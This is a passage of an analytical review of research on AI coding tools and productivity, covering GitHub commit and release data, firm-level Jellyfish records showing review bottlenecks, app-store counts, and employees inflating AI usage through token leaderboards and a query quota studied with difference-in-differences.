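The cumulative figures are sums across each row. The total rise in commits is 36% after the first step, 145% (36 + 109) after the second and 179% after the third, which the paper rounds to 40%, 140% and 180%. The 30% for releases is 10% plus 20%. No group of developers went through all three steps, because the autocomplete estimate comes from 2022 and the others from 2025. If the gain from synchronous agents came on top of output that autocomplete had already raised, the two gains would multiply, and commits would rise by 184% (1.359 × 2.091 = 2.84).

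The averages also combine tools with very different results. Claude Code adopters made 199% more commits and had 29% more releases, while adopters of Copilot's synchronous agent made 43% more commits with almost no increase in releases. The researchers can't tell whether the tools or their users explain the gap. Demirer and colleagues disclose that Demirer and Musolff are paid research consultants for Microsoft, though this result doesn't favor Microsoft's own agent.

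A further difficulty is that the study averages each person's percentage change, so that a hobbyist counts as much as a full-time programmer. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 13% more commits. The distinction matters here because the busiest developers gained least. When the researchers split users of synchronous agents into tenths by their earlier output, they found:

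| Increase | Least active tenth | Second-busiest tenth | Busiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 13,109% | 14% | −3% |
| Commits | 1,285% | 25% | 12% |
| Pull requests | 262% | 26% | 9% |
| Releases | 59% | 10% | −1% |

Demirer and colleagues ranked developers separately for each row, so a column doesn't follow one fixed group. Even so, the steep drop from the gain in lines to the gain in releases comes from the less active developers. They describe the pattern as robust at all levels of activity, but the busiest fifth gained little in lines, so that gain could not shrink much by the release stage. The 741% average is therefore a poor guide to how much more code these developers wrote in total.

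### How the study counts releases

The researchers measure a developer's weekly releases by counting how many of the projects the developer committed to in the past 12 weeks had a release that week, whoever made it. A developer who contributes to two projects, each with a release every ten weeks, averages 0.2 releases a week. If an agent makes it easy to contribute to a third such project, the average rises to 0.3, a gain of 50%, although no project releases more often. Users of synchronous agents worked on 26% more projects, which could account for much of their 20% gain in releases.

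The release figure also covers far fewer people. The researchers measure change relative to earlier output, so they had to drop everyone without a release in the 11 weeks before adoption. That leaves about 14,000 of the 121,000 adoptions used in the estimates for agents. It excludes anyone who used Claude Code to finish and release a first program, which is one of the most obvious ways an agent could add to the supply of software. People who already release software may also be busier than average. If so, part of the fall from 741% to 20% reflects a difference between the two groups of people rather than a loss between writing code and releasing software.

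Time may also matter, because the effect on releases built up gradually and a large program begun with an agent could easily take longer than 30 weeks to ship. A release is also a crude unit, since it may contain a year's work or a one-line security fix. Many websites have no releases in this sense, because their developers put each change online as soon as it is merged.

The Docker test also leaves more doubt about releases than about commits, because activity bias could explain a much larger share of the release gain. Docker adopters had 12% more releases in weeks 21 to 30, which is more than the gain from autocomplete. Subtracting that from the 20% gain for synchronous agents leaves 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5, so the remaining gain could be zero. This subtraction may be too strict, because Docker is a packaging tool and could itself help people release software.

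### Public projects and company code

Microsoft's records for November 2025 show that public traces identified only 24% of the people who used an asynchronous agent. The rest used it only in private repositories. The researchers could see 73% of the agent use by the people they identified. They conclude that the data represent these developers' work well, which is reasonable, but this provides little information about the other 76%.

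Company code usually has to pass reviewers, security checks and a product manager, while Hua found that developers on public GitHub mostly merge their own pull requests, so the later stages are probably slower in companies. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites data on 28 million workflows from CircleCI, a service that automatically builds and tests code. In that data, there is a lot of activity on side branches, where developers prepare changes, but throughput on the main branch is flat or falling. Demirer and colleagues collected commits only from main branches, so their figures for lines and commits exclude code that stalls before reaching the main branch.

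### The weak-link model

The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Files need lines of code plus someone to organize them, and a release needs finished projects plus someone to test and package them. When one stage holds back the rest (economists call it a weak link), speeding up the other stages helps only a little.

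How much extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher the elasticity, the more easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

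With equal weights on machine output *X* and human effort *H*, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

*Y* = (0.5*X*⁻³ + 0.5*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If *X* and *H* are both 1, then *Y* is 1. Doubling *X* raises *Y* to 1.21. Raising *X* tenfold makes the bracket 0.0005 + 0.5 = 0.5005, which raises *Y* to 1.26. Even with unlimited machine output, *Y* can't rise by more than 26%, because the second term stays at 0.5. This limit depends heavily on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, *Y* could at most double, and at 0.75 it could rise to at most 8 times its starting value.

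The ceiling also depends on human effort staying fixed. If the developer uses the time saved on coding to raise *H* by half, *Y* rises by 89% instead of 26%. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that people would shift their effort this way, but leave it out because the full model has no simple solution. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer advises firms to make a similar shift, with smaller coding teams and more resources for merging, releasing and maintaining software.

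The researchers' own estimate puts a weight of about 0.75 on the previous stage's output instead of 0.5, which raises the ceiling for a single stage to 59%. They chose the weight and the elasticity together to fit the autocomplete results, taking the 228% rise in lines as given. They did not test the formula on Docker, but it fits the Docker results almost as well when it starts from the 183% rise in lines among Docker adopters:

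| Increase | Autocomplete, predicted | Autocomplete, measured | Docker, predicted | Docker, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% | 52% | 68% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% | 29% | 23% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% | 19% | 22% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% | 13% | 4% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% | 9% | 12% |

This is still consistent with the weak-link idea, since a burst of code written by hand would meet the same human bottlenecks. But both sets of results use the same unstable line counts and unusual measure of releases, so the shared pattern could also come from the measurement. The researchers call the exercise suggestive and don't claim to have identified the true production process.

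If the release figure is right, the model does support Demirer and colleagues' conclusion that synchronous agents help with more than writing lines. With these values, even an infinite number of extra lines would raise releases by only about 9% after five stages, but the measured gain from those agents is 20%. They expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over later stages.

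muratbuffalo (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a blog post named after the paper, doubts that programming is as linear as the model assumes. The post restates the results using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction *P* of the work speeds up by a factor *S*, the whole job speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *P*) + *P* / *S*). Taking commits as the part and releases as the whole gives a *P* of about 35% for autocomplete and 32% for synchronous agents, so releases could never rise by much more than half. The stability of *P* is less impressive than it looks, because using lines instead of commits gives 13% and 19%.

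### New apps and their users

A release on GitHub may have no users, so the researchers also counted new programs in four online stores up to May 2026. They treated a new program as having almost no audience if, in its first three months, it had fewer than 10 ratings in Apple's store, 100 downloads in Google's or 10 downloads in Chrome's.

| Store | New programs a month, earlier | New programs a month, spring 2026 | Share with almost no audience, change during 2025 |
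|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 | 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 | Small rise |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 | 18% to 31% |

SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration. The combined use of each month's new programs over their first three months was roughly stable in the Apple and Google stores and kept falling in the Chrome store.

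Estimates from Sensor Tower, an app-analytics firm, show a similar contrast between new apps and downloads. Apple's store gained an estimated 600,000 new apps in 2025 and 560,000 in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in the same period a year earlier (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). Downloads rose by just 2% (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*).

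AI is a likely cause of the surge but may not be the only one. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (2026) reports that the number of new apps fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, so even after 2025's growth it was still about a third below its 2016 level. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) attributes the surge to both AI tools and the discovery that an unknown app could gain millions of downloads through TikTok.

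Demirer and colleagues argue that flat total use rules out both a wave of new hits and many small successes that add up. That seems right for the first three months. They also consider whether people are switching to new apps that suit them better, which could benefit users without raising total use. They reject this because a growing share of new apps reaches almost nobody, but the number of successful apps can rise even while the success rate falls. If Apple's store went from 40,000 new apps a month to 70,000 while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would rise from 8,400 to 9,800. Ratings are also a weak measure of use, since many people never rate an app they rely on.

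Use could stay flat even if the number of good apps doubled, because people have limited time and see only a few apps in search results, so more apps would compete for the same number of downloads. The researchers say their data can't distinguish this crowding from low quality. The stores also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which can be worth its cost without downloads or ratings.

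## Engineering records from 718 firms

Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, used records from Jellyfish, which sells engineering analytics, to follow software work from the first lines of code to the finished task. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million work events by 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. After adopting coding agents, the firms produced about 30% more lines of code but did not complete significantly more tasks.

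### Following a task through five systems

Jellyfish's customers connect it to their staff records, code host, task tracker, calendars and AI tools. In the earlier example of the shop that rounded prices wrongly, a manager reports the fault as an issue in Jira, a task tracker, and assigns it to an engineer. The engineer's calendar shows how much of the day went to meetings. GitHub has the commits, the pull request and the reviewer's comments, while Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code supply data on AI use. The issue counts as resolved once the corrected code is running on the live site. A larger project, such as a new checkout page, is an epic, which groups many issues.

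These records still don't cover sales or customer use, so a resolved issue shows that a team finished a task but not how much the work was worth.

### Why the study compares firms

Comparisons between individual developers depend heavily on who chooses to use AI. *Agentic Code Review* cites data from GitClear, which sells code analytics. Daily AI users in that data produced about four times as much as non-users, but only about 12% more than they had a year earlier. GitClear's Bill Harding acknowledges that selection explains even part of the 12% gain, because stronger developers were more likely to be in the AI group.

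Chen and Stratton instead use a staggered difference-in-differences design that compares whole firms that adopted a tool with firms that adopted later or not at all. Before buying a tool, a firm typically gathers information, gets security and legal approval, and runs a small pilot. Chen and Stratton argue that the time this takes varies for reasons plausibly unrelated to how fast the firm is growing.

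The argument works well against activity bias, because one engineer's busy week doesn't speed up a legal review. It is less convincing about differences between firms, because executives planning a big release may rush a purchase, and a firm whose management is improving may both approve tools sooner and finish more work.

Comparing firms also captures an agent's effect on its users' colleagues. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers who each open 10 pull requests a month. Forty of them adopt an agent and open 50% more, while the other 60 spend so much extra time reviewing that they open 10% fewer. Monthly pull requests rise from 400 to 600 among users and fall from 600 to 540 among the rest, so the firm's total rises by 14%. Comparing users with non-users would give a gain of 67% (1.5 / 0.9 = 1.67), because the reviewers' lost output would count as a benefit of the agent.

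### How partial uptake dilutes the estimate

A firm counts as an adopter even if few of its engineers use the tool. In an earlier analysis of Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from when a firm began using a business license for Copilot or Cursor, even though most of its engineers may not have used either tool by then.

If engineers are equally productive and the agent doesn't affect non-users, then:

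firm-level gain = (share of engineers who use the agent) × (average gain per user)

If uptake is 40% and each user's output rises by 50%, the firm's output rises by 20%. If uptake later reaches 60%, the firm's gain becomes 30%, although the agent has not improved. Chen and Stratton think this dilution probably explains why their estimates for code are at the low end of recent research.

Hidden use can reduce the estimate further, as it does in comparisons on GitHub. Engineers at firms without a license may use agents through personal accounts. Some engineers at adopting firms may have used an agent before the official adoption date, so the "before" figures would already include part of their gain.

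### More code, but few more finished tasks

Chen and Stratton revised the paper on November 14, extending the data to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the new results, which cover 655 firms. The table shows changes after adoption. In it, "assistants" are tools that suggest code as a person types or answer questions in a chat.

| Outcome | Assistants, data to March 2026 | Agents, data to March 2026 | Agents, data to August 2026 |
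|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% | +44% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% | – |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |

In the August version, Chen and Stratton could rule out agents raising completed work by more than 12%. This is good evidence that 30% more code does not mean 30% more finished work. Partial uptake can't explain the gap, because both figures come from the same firms with the same uptake. At 40% uptake, with no effect on non-users, a 30% rise in a firm's code would be a 75% rise per user, and the 12% ceiling on the rise in completed work would be a 30% ceiling per user.

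Gains below the ceiling could still matter to an employer. If 100 engineers cost $200,000 each a year, 5% more output for the same pay is worth about $1 million a year. That would roughly cover the engineers' tokens at $856 a month each, the April 2026 rate at the company that set a target of doubling merged pull requests. The ceiling is an average, so some firms could have gained much more than 12% while others gained nothing or saw output fall.

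The November estimate of 13.7% is above the earlier ceiling, but the two results are compatible because the ceiling applied to a different set of firms and an earlier period. Newer agents, wider uptake within firms and the change in the sample could each have raised the estimate. Completed tasks still rose much less than pull requests, so the evidence that part of the gain in code doesn't carry through to finished work has held up better than the evidence that finished work didn't increase at all.

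### Whether a Jira issue is a stable unit

People decide how much work goes into a Jira issue, and AI may change how they divide it. Suppose a manager used to split each new checkout page into 12 issues, and a team resolved 24 issues a month, enough for two pages. Once the engineers have agents, the manager splits the same kind of page into 8 larger issues. The team still resolves 24 issues a month but now finishes three pages, a 50% increase in output.

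To test whether issues became larger after adoption, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each one. The average predicted length didn't change detectably. This makes a large shift toward bigger issues less likely, but the test can only detect changes that appear in the model's inputs. If the model relies on written descriptions, and managers now describe larger jobs as briefly as they used to describe small ones, the test will miss the change. The number of epics, which represent whole projects or features, didn't rise significantly either. But managers can redefine epics too, and a project begun with an agent may not have been finished by March 2026.

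Issue counts leave out some useful work. Engineers at Anthropic reported using Claude for small tools and extra tests that they would otherwise have skipped, and at many firms nobody would open an issue for these. The count can also stay flat because managers assign no more issues than before, even if engineers finish them sooner.

### No clear change in employment

The August version found no significant effect of AI on employment, but its estimate for total employment was much more precise than its estimate for engineers. For agents, Chen and Stratton could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment, measured by the number of people who list the firm as their employer on LinkedIn. They could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers, counted as active workers on Jellyfish, so the estimate is consistent with a firm of 200 engineers losing 27 of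 them.

The tighter figure leaves the effect on engineers uncertain. If engineers make up 15% of a firm's staff, losing 13.8% of them reduces total employment by 2.1%. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would also miss any change that affected both groups equally, for example if firms in both groups hired fewer junior programmers because of what they expected from AI.

### What happened in code review

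Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code and finished work largely to code review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written account of the August version, gives these figures for the period after firms adopted agents:

- Average review time rose by 49%.
- Reviewers requested changes on about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%.
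- Comments per pull request rose by 35%.
- The share of workers who did any reviewing rose by 14%.

The increase in requested changes could offset most of the rise in pull requests, leaving a much smaller rise in work that is ready to use. Before adoption, reviewers asked for changes on 13 of every 100 pull requests and let 87 through. With 23% more pull requests and changes requested on 25% of them, reviewers would ask for changes on about 31 of 123 and let 92 through, only 6% more than before. This is a rough calculation because it multiplies averages from different firms.

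The size of the average pull request didn't change significantly. Pipeline Mag infers that agents' drafts were less finished than people's, since reviewers weren't simply reading longer changes. That is plausible, but reviewers may also have become stricter. One engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed said that after AI-generated code caused outages, a new rule required a senior colleague to approve such code. A firm could separate the two explanations by asking reviewers to judge a sample of changes without telling them which ones an agent wrote.

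AI reviewers had done little to relieve the pressure by March 2026. Nearly 80% of the firms had used one, but these tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. At the company that set the doubling target, by contrast, AI came to review most pull requests. The typical firm in Jellyfish's data seems to have kept its human checks and accepted longer waits.

In the November update, according to Woodruff, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once they began. Chen and Stratton estimate that labor spent on coding fell 22.7% and labor spent on review rose 43.4%. Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly, because people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, compared with the 17.2% they would have done if firms had assigned reviewers at random.

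Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff took this as evidence that reviewers were catching the extra faults, despite having argued two days earlier that most teams were approving code with little scrutiny. The result is encouraging, but some faults may not have been found or filed in Jira, and the paper has no data on outages.

Chen and Stratton use a model to project how much the review bottleneck could limit software output. As in the weak-link model of GitHub releases, faster coding alone can raise output only so far. If review continues at its current pace, output is projected to rise by 57.8% by 2031 and then level off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, the projected rise is 341.4%. The gap between the two figures depends on assumptions about future coding and review, so it is much less certain than the measured delays.

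### Other panels of firms

Cursor, DX and Faros AI also have records from many companies, and each has a commercial interest in what those records show. Sarkar's 2025 study examined firms that use Cursor's agent, and Cursor benefits directly from a large estimated gain because it sells that agent. Chen and Stratton's estimates for code are broadly consistent with recent research, in which they include Sarkar's study, but are lower than most of the estimates in that research.

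DX sells tools for measuring developer productivity, so it benefits if customers believe that AI's benefits are hard to see without careful measurement. Its *AI productivity gains* covers more than 400 engineering organizations over 16 months. AI use rose by 65% on average, and the median organization merged just under 8% more pull requests. The mean increase in merged pull requests was about 11%, which suggests that a few organizations gained much more than the rest. DX says it doesn't yet know whether the largest gains are real or inflated.

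DX's analysts chose customers with more than 100 engineers and over 75% of developers using AI each month, and left out those that had gone through mergers, stock-market listings or major regulatory changes. They then compared each organization with its own past. This avoids comparing organizations that are enthusiastic about AI with skeptical ones, but without a comparison group, the analysts can't separate the effects of AI from those of anything else that changed over those 16 months.

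The 8% from DX and the 23% from Chen and Stratton measure different things. DX estimates how output changed as AI use grew, often from an already substantial level, and includes older kinds of tools. For example, if the share of developers using AI rose by 65%, from 50% to 82.5%, and only the new users' output changed, an 8% gain for the whole organization would mean a gain of about 25% for each new user (8 / 0.325).

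In follow-up interviews, DX heard that coding isn't the main constraint. It also cites a Microsoft study in which developers spent only about 14% of their time coding. If AI reduced that time to zero and developers spread the saving across all their work, they could complete about 16% more (1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.16). Saved coding time alone can't explain the 23% rise in pull requests at Jellyfish's customers. Their engineers must also have shifted time toward code, split the work differently or used agents for more than coding.

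Faros AI, which also sells engineering analytics, compared teams by how much they used AI. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* summarizes the company's June 2025 results for more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. The high-adoption teams finished 21% more tasks than the others and merged 98% more pull requests, but their reviews took 91% longer. The comparison has the selection problem that Chen and Stratton's design tries to avoid.

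High-adoption teams merged about 64% more pull requests per completed task, based on Faros's figures (1.98 / 1.21 = 1.64). Their pull requests were also 154% larger, whereas Chen and Stratton found no significant change in size. If pull requests have more than doubled in size, as Faros reports, reviewers could be slower simply because they have more to read.

Michels and colleagues cite team-level telemetry showing a far larger increase in review time, 441%. Estimates of 49%, 91% and 441% are too far apart to average. They may come from different kinds of teams or define review time differently. For example, some may include time spent waiting overnight for a colleague. Michels and colleagues give vendors' publications their lowest rating for trustworthiness and use them only as a rough guide that needs support from other sources.

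*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes a similar bottleneck in data from CircleCI, which sells automated building and testing. The data cover more than 22 million automated workflows from August 2026. On a typical day, 40% more workflows were active on side branches than in the first quarter, but most teams weren't delivering faster. The backlog of started work persisted even though code was passing its automated tests more often than earlier in the year, which reduced one cause of delay.

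### The firms that buy engineering analytics

In a September 2026 announcement, Jellyfish markets itself as an "AI Impact Platform" (Jellyfish, 2026). A finding that AI speeds up coding without clearly raising output gives its customers a reason to buy more measurement. Jellyfish reviewed the paper only for proprietary information, so this interest did not necessarily affect the results, but it does affect how the company presents them. When Jellyfish introduced a preliminary version based on 500 companies, it said its own data showed pull requests moving through the process faster. The later versions of the paper found that reviews had become slower.

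The platform's customers are unusual. They have enough engineers to need tracking software, they keep their work in systems the platform can read, and their managers are willing to pay for measurement. The 718 firms average nearly 1,000 workers each over the five years. Woodruff suspects that such firms are more disciplined than most, which could mean stricter review and therefore a larger bottleneck. Engineers who know that managers watch their pull requests may also split their work into smaller pieces than engineers elsewhere.

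Difference-in-differences can remove stable differences between early and late adopters among these customers, but it can't correct for differences between these customers and firms that never buy such a platform. A three-person startup whose programmers merge their own code has almost no review queue, so an agent could raise its output by more than the Jellyfish estimates suggest. A government agency with decades-old systems and a separate approval board could see a smaller gain. Organizations of both kinds are largely missing from these panels, as are freelancers.

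## How token leaderboards and query quotas distort usage figures

Counts of AI use are even easier to inflate than counts of pull requests, because no colleague has to approve a query or token before it counts. In 2026, employees at several large technology companies ran AI tools on work nobody needed in order to raise their recorded use, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Some wanted to rank high on a leaderboard of token consumption, and others wanted to reach a minimum their employer had set. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous employees who spoke to reporters, so it shows that people did this but not how common it was. The best measurement comes from a Chinese medical-device company that set a quota for the use of a chat assistant.

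### The leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model, which covered the company's 85,000-plus employees and gave its top users titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the top user consumed 281 billion. That is about 400 times the average per employee.

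Estimates of what this cost vary widely. Munis values the top user's tokens at $1.4 million, using a price of $5 per million tokens. The Pragmatic Engineer values the whole 60 trillion at $900 million, which implies a price of $15 per million, but suggests discounts could have cut Meta's bill to somewhere above $100 million.

The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the news site The Information reported on it. A notice on the page said this was because its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta said it had not asked for the removal. Engineers at Meta told The Pragmatic Engineer that many developers ran agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result, and that those at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work. One engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra activity as training data for its next coding model, but acknowledged that nobody had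 said so.

Amazon's KiroRank leaderboard scored staff on their use of Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, summarizes a Financial Times report from May 12 that employees were running the company's AI on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon closed the leaderboard on May 29, according to Fortune (2026). 404 Media and Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) give both the company's and the employees' accounts.

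| Question | Amazon's account | Employees' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| What was the leaderboard? | A beta project that employees built, never a formal or approved tool | A ranking that people across the company could see, with badges as rewards |
| Why did it close? | It had achieved its goal of making staff aware of what AI can do | It was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste |
| Did usage affect reviews? | Amazon doesn't track usage as a performance metric | One employee cheated after hearing in a performance review that they used AI too little |

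The two accounts of reviews can both be true, because a manager can mention an employee's token count in conversation even if no formal metric includes it. The employees' explanation for the leaderboard's closure looks stronger. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, quotes Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, telling staff "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". He would have had little reason to say this if the leaderboard had been closed only because it had succeeded.

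### Usage figures and careers

In October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its engineers about AI and their careers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) calls counts of tokens, tool adoption and code changes "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters, but it also reports that the company's measures of AI use correlate well with the outputs it cares about. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the memo's conclusion that engineers may use these metrics, "with care and judgement", when they think about their careers. The memo also tells engineers that it is "a finding, not a failing" if AI doesn't help their work, and that they should document why.

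Tilo points out that the memo leaves open whether the metrics count in formal reviews or promotions. The correlation it claims is also a weak reason to judge anyone by token use. Selection and activity bias could produce such a correlation even if the AI adds nothing, and a correlation measured before people began inflating their counts may not last. The memo gives better advice when it tells managers to ask why teams in the lowest tenth use so little AI and to check whether delivery in the highest tenth has risen to match usage.

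Other employers have tied AI more directly to how they judge staff. Meta's head of personnel told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, though impact is not the same as token use. An engineer at Salesforce told The Pragmatic Engineer that the company displayed a minimum expected spend, recently $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, and let everyone look up their colleagues' totals. Many developers there reportedly aim slightly above the average. If everyone spent 5% more than the previous month's average, spending would rise by about 80% in a year, even if the work stayed the same.

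A Microsoft engineer described inflating token use for fear of looking like someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked the AI questions the documentation already answered, had it build features nobody planned to use, and gave it jobs that would have been faster to do by hand.

### A quota of 200 queries a month

The medical-device company employs around 9,000 people. In March 2025 it gave its non-production staff, about 5,000 people in sales, research, technical support and administration, an AI assistant that could search its technical documents and customer records. Only 14.8% used it in the first month. The chief executive's office then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target received a warning the first time and could later be fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

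Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, obtained the text and time of every query. They first looked for bunching, where an unusual number of people land exactly at the point where a rule changes what they gain or lose. Of the monthly totals above zero, 12% were exactly 200 and 95% were no higher than 220. If employees had asked for help only when they needed it, about as many should have ended the month at 190 or 210 as at 200. Employees also rushed to meet the deadline, with each workday's share of the month's queries rising from about 3% in the first half of the month to 7% to 8% in the last few days.

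Bunching shows that the quota determined how many queries people sent, but not how many of those queries were useless. Someone with 150 real questions might have added 50 pointless ones, while someone with 250 might have stopped at 200. To tell these cases apart, the researchers classified the text in two ways:

- A query was *repeated* if it exactly matched an earlier one by the same employee in the same month.
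- A language model sorted queries into clearly work-related, weakly work-related, and personal or *off-task*. It saw the employee's position, branch and department, but not the date or which target applied.

To check the model's labels, three people independently labeled 1,000 random queries. Cohen's kappa between the model's labels and the majority label was 0.815, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

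Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. The true share of padding could be higher, because this count misses old questions resubmitted with one word changed and work-related questions, such as one about a medical device, that the employee could already answer. It could also be lower, because some people repeat a question in the hope of a better answer, and some would have asked for a wedding speech even without a quota.

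The 31% also can't be applied to programmers, because this assistant was a chat tool, not a coding agent. Employees had to submit every counted query themselves, whereas one instruction to a coding agent can set off hours of activity. The rewards also differed, since a leaderboard sets no target after which people can stop.

### After the company halved the target

After three months, branches reported that employees found the quota too time-consuming. Headquarters cut it to 100 in a memo that some branches treated as binding and others as a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched to the new quota in July, 8 switched later in the year, and 15 still enforced the old one in December.

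This confusion let Gong and colleagues use difference-in-differences to compare employees in branches that had switched with those in branches that had not. The spike in each branch's totals moved from 200 to 100 only when that branch switched, which is the clearest evidence that the quota caused the spike.

| Monthly outcome per employee | Change under the lower target | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
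| All queries | −28.7 (30% of the average) | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales, sales staff only | +7% | About +1% to +15% |

Repeated and off-task queries therefore made up about 90% of the decline. Useful queries may still have fallen noticeably. Before the change, branches averaged about 58 non-repeated, work-related queries per employee a month, so the interval allows a loss of up to a quarter of them. When the researchers let each branch have its own trend, the estimated loss grew from 2.7 to 8.7.

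The average also combines two groups whose useful queries changed in opposite directions. Employees who had previously been close to 200 sent about 59 fewer queries a month, including about 20 fewer that were useful by the study's definition. Everyone else sent 14 more useful queries and 13 fewer repeated or off-task ones. The higher quota thus seems to have sustained some useful work among those who were just meeting it.

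The rise in sales is the most striking result and the least certain. It comes from just over 500 sales employees in eight branches, though it hardly changed when Gong and colleagues dropped any one branch. It is also surprisingly large. In the study's data, each additional repeated or off-task query is associated with 0.025% lower sales for the same person. Sales staff sent 28 fewer of these queries a month, which would predict a gain of about 0.7%, a tenth of the measured rise. Less disruption at the end of the month or better use of the assistant could explain more of the rise, but the researchers can't separate these explanations.

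### Paying for one task among several

The standard economic analysis of this problem is a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, which Gong and colleagues cite. It considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In a simple version with two tasks:

pay = *s* + *b* × *t₁*

cost of effort to the worker = *C*(*t₁* + *t₂*)

Here *t₁* is effort on the measured task, *t₂* is effort on the unmeasured one, *s* is a fixed salary and *b* is the reward for measured effort. The strain on the worker depends only on total effort, so an hour on either task is equally tiring. If *b* is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and may as well divide the time as the employer asks. If *b* is even slightly positive, the worker gains by spending every hour on the measured task, and *t₂* falls to zero. An employer who needs both tasks may therefore do best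 to pay a plain salary, even though it could measure and reward one of them.

Workers tend to shift their effort toward what is counted, but they don't usually abandon everything else, because they care about their work and managers notice some of it. A usage quota can help or harm depending on its level. Suppose an employee works 160 hours a month and each hour of ordinary work is worth $100 to the employer. The first 10 hours with an AI assistant are worth $150 each, and any further hours with it are worth nothing. Without AI, the month is worth $16,000. A quota that takes 10 hours to meet raises this to $16,500, while one that takes 20 hours lowers it to $15,500.

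A usage quota also counts useful and useless queries equally, so an employee who is short of time will meet it with whichever kind is quicker to produce, usually the useless kind. With a coding agent, an engineer can leave a pointless task running overnight and lose hardly any working time, so the main cost is the employer's token bill.

### Inflated use in vendor totals and returns per token

Padding at one company can affect statistics outside that company. The Star's *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their revenue from companies that pay for tokens as well as subscriptions. A pointless query at such a company therefore adds to the vendor's usage totals and revenue just as a useful one does.

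The effect on total revenue is probably limited. Roytburg quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, who put OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at an annual rate of more than $70 billion and doubted that the largest technology companies supplied a disproportionate share. Only some of Meta's 60 trillion tokens were padding, and if all of them cost $100 million a month, that spending would equal less than 2% of the combined revenue, or about 15% at the full list price.

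Changes over time are harder to interpret, because companies that had encouraged heavy use soon began to restrict it. SemiAnalysis reports that Uber spent its annual budget for Claude Code and Codex in four months, then limited employees to $1,500 a month unless they got approval for more. Bratton and Holmes report in *AT&T Throttles Some Employees’ AI Usage as ‘Tokenminimizing’ Arrives* that Meta also began to limit staff spending on AI from Anthropic and others. Token use could therefore rise in the spring and fall in the autumn without any change in how useful the tools were.

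Tom's Hardware distinguishes adoption, which it regards as a durable source of demand, from intensity of use, which people can game. Adoption is harder to inflate in one respect, since an employee who sends a thousand pointless queries still counts as one user. But employees can still inflate it when adoption itself is the target. Amazon wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week. If 600 of 1,000 developers had a real use for it and another 250 opened it once a week to be counted, the rate would be 85%, and the company would appear to have met its goal.

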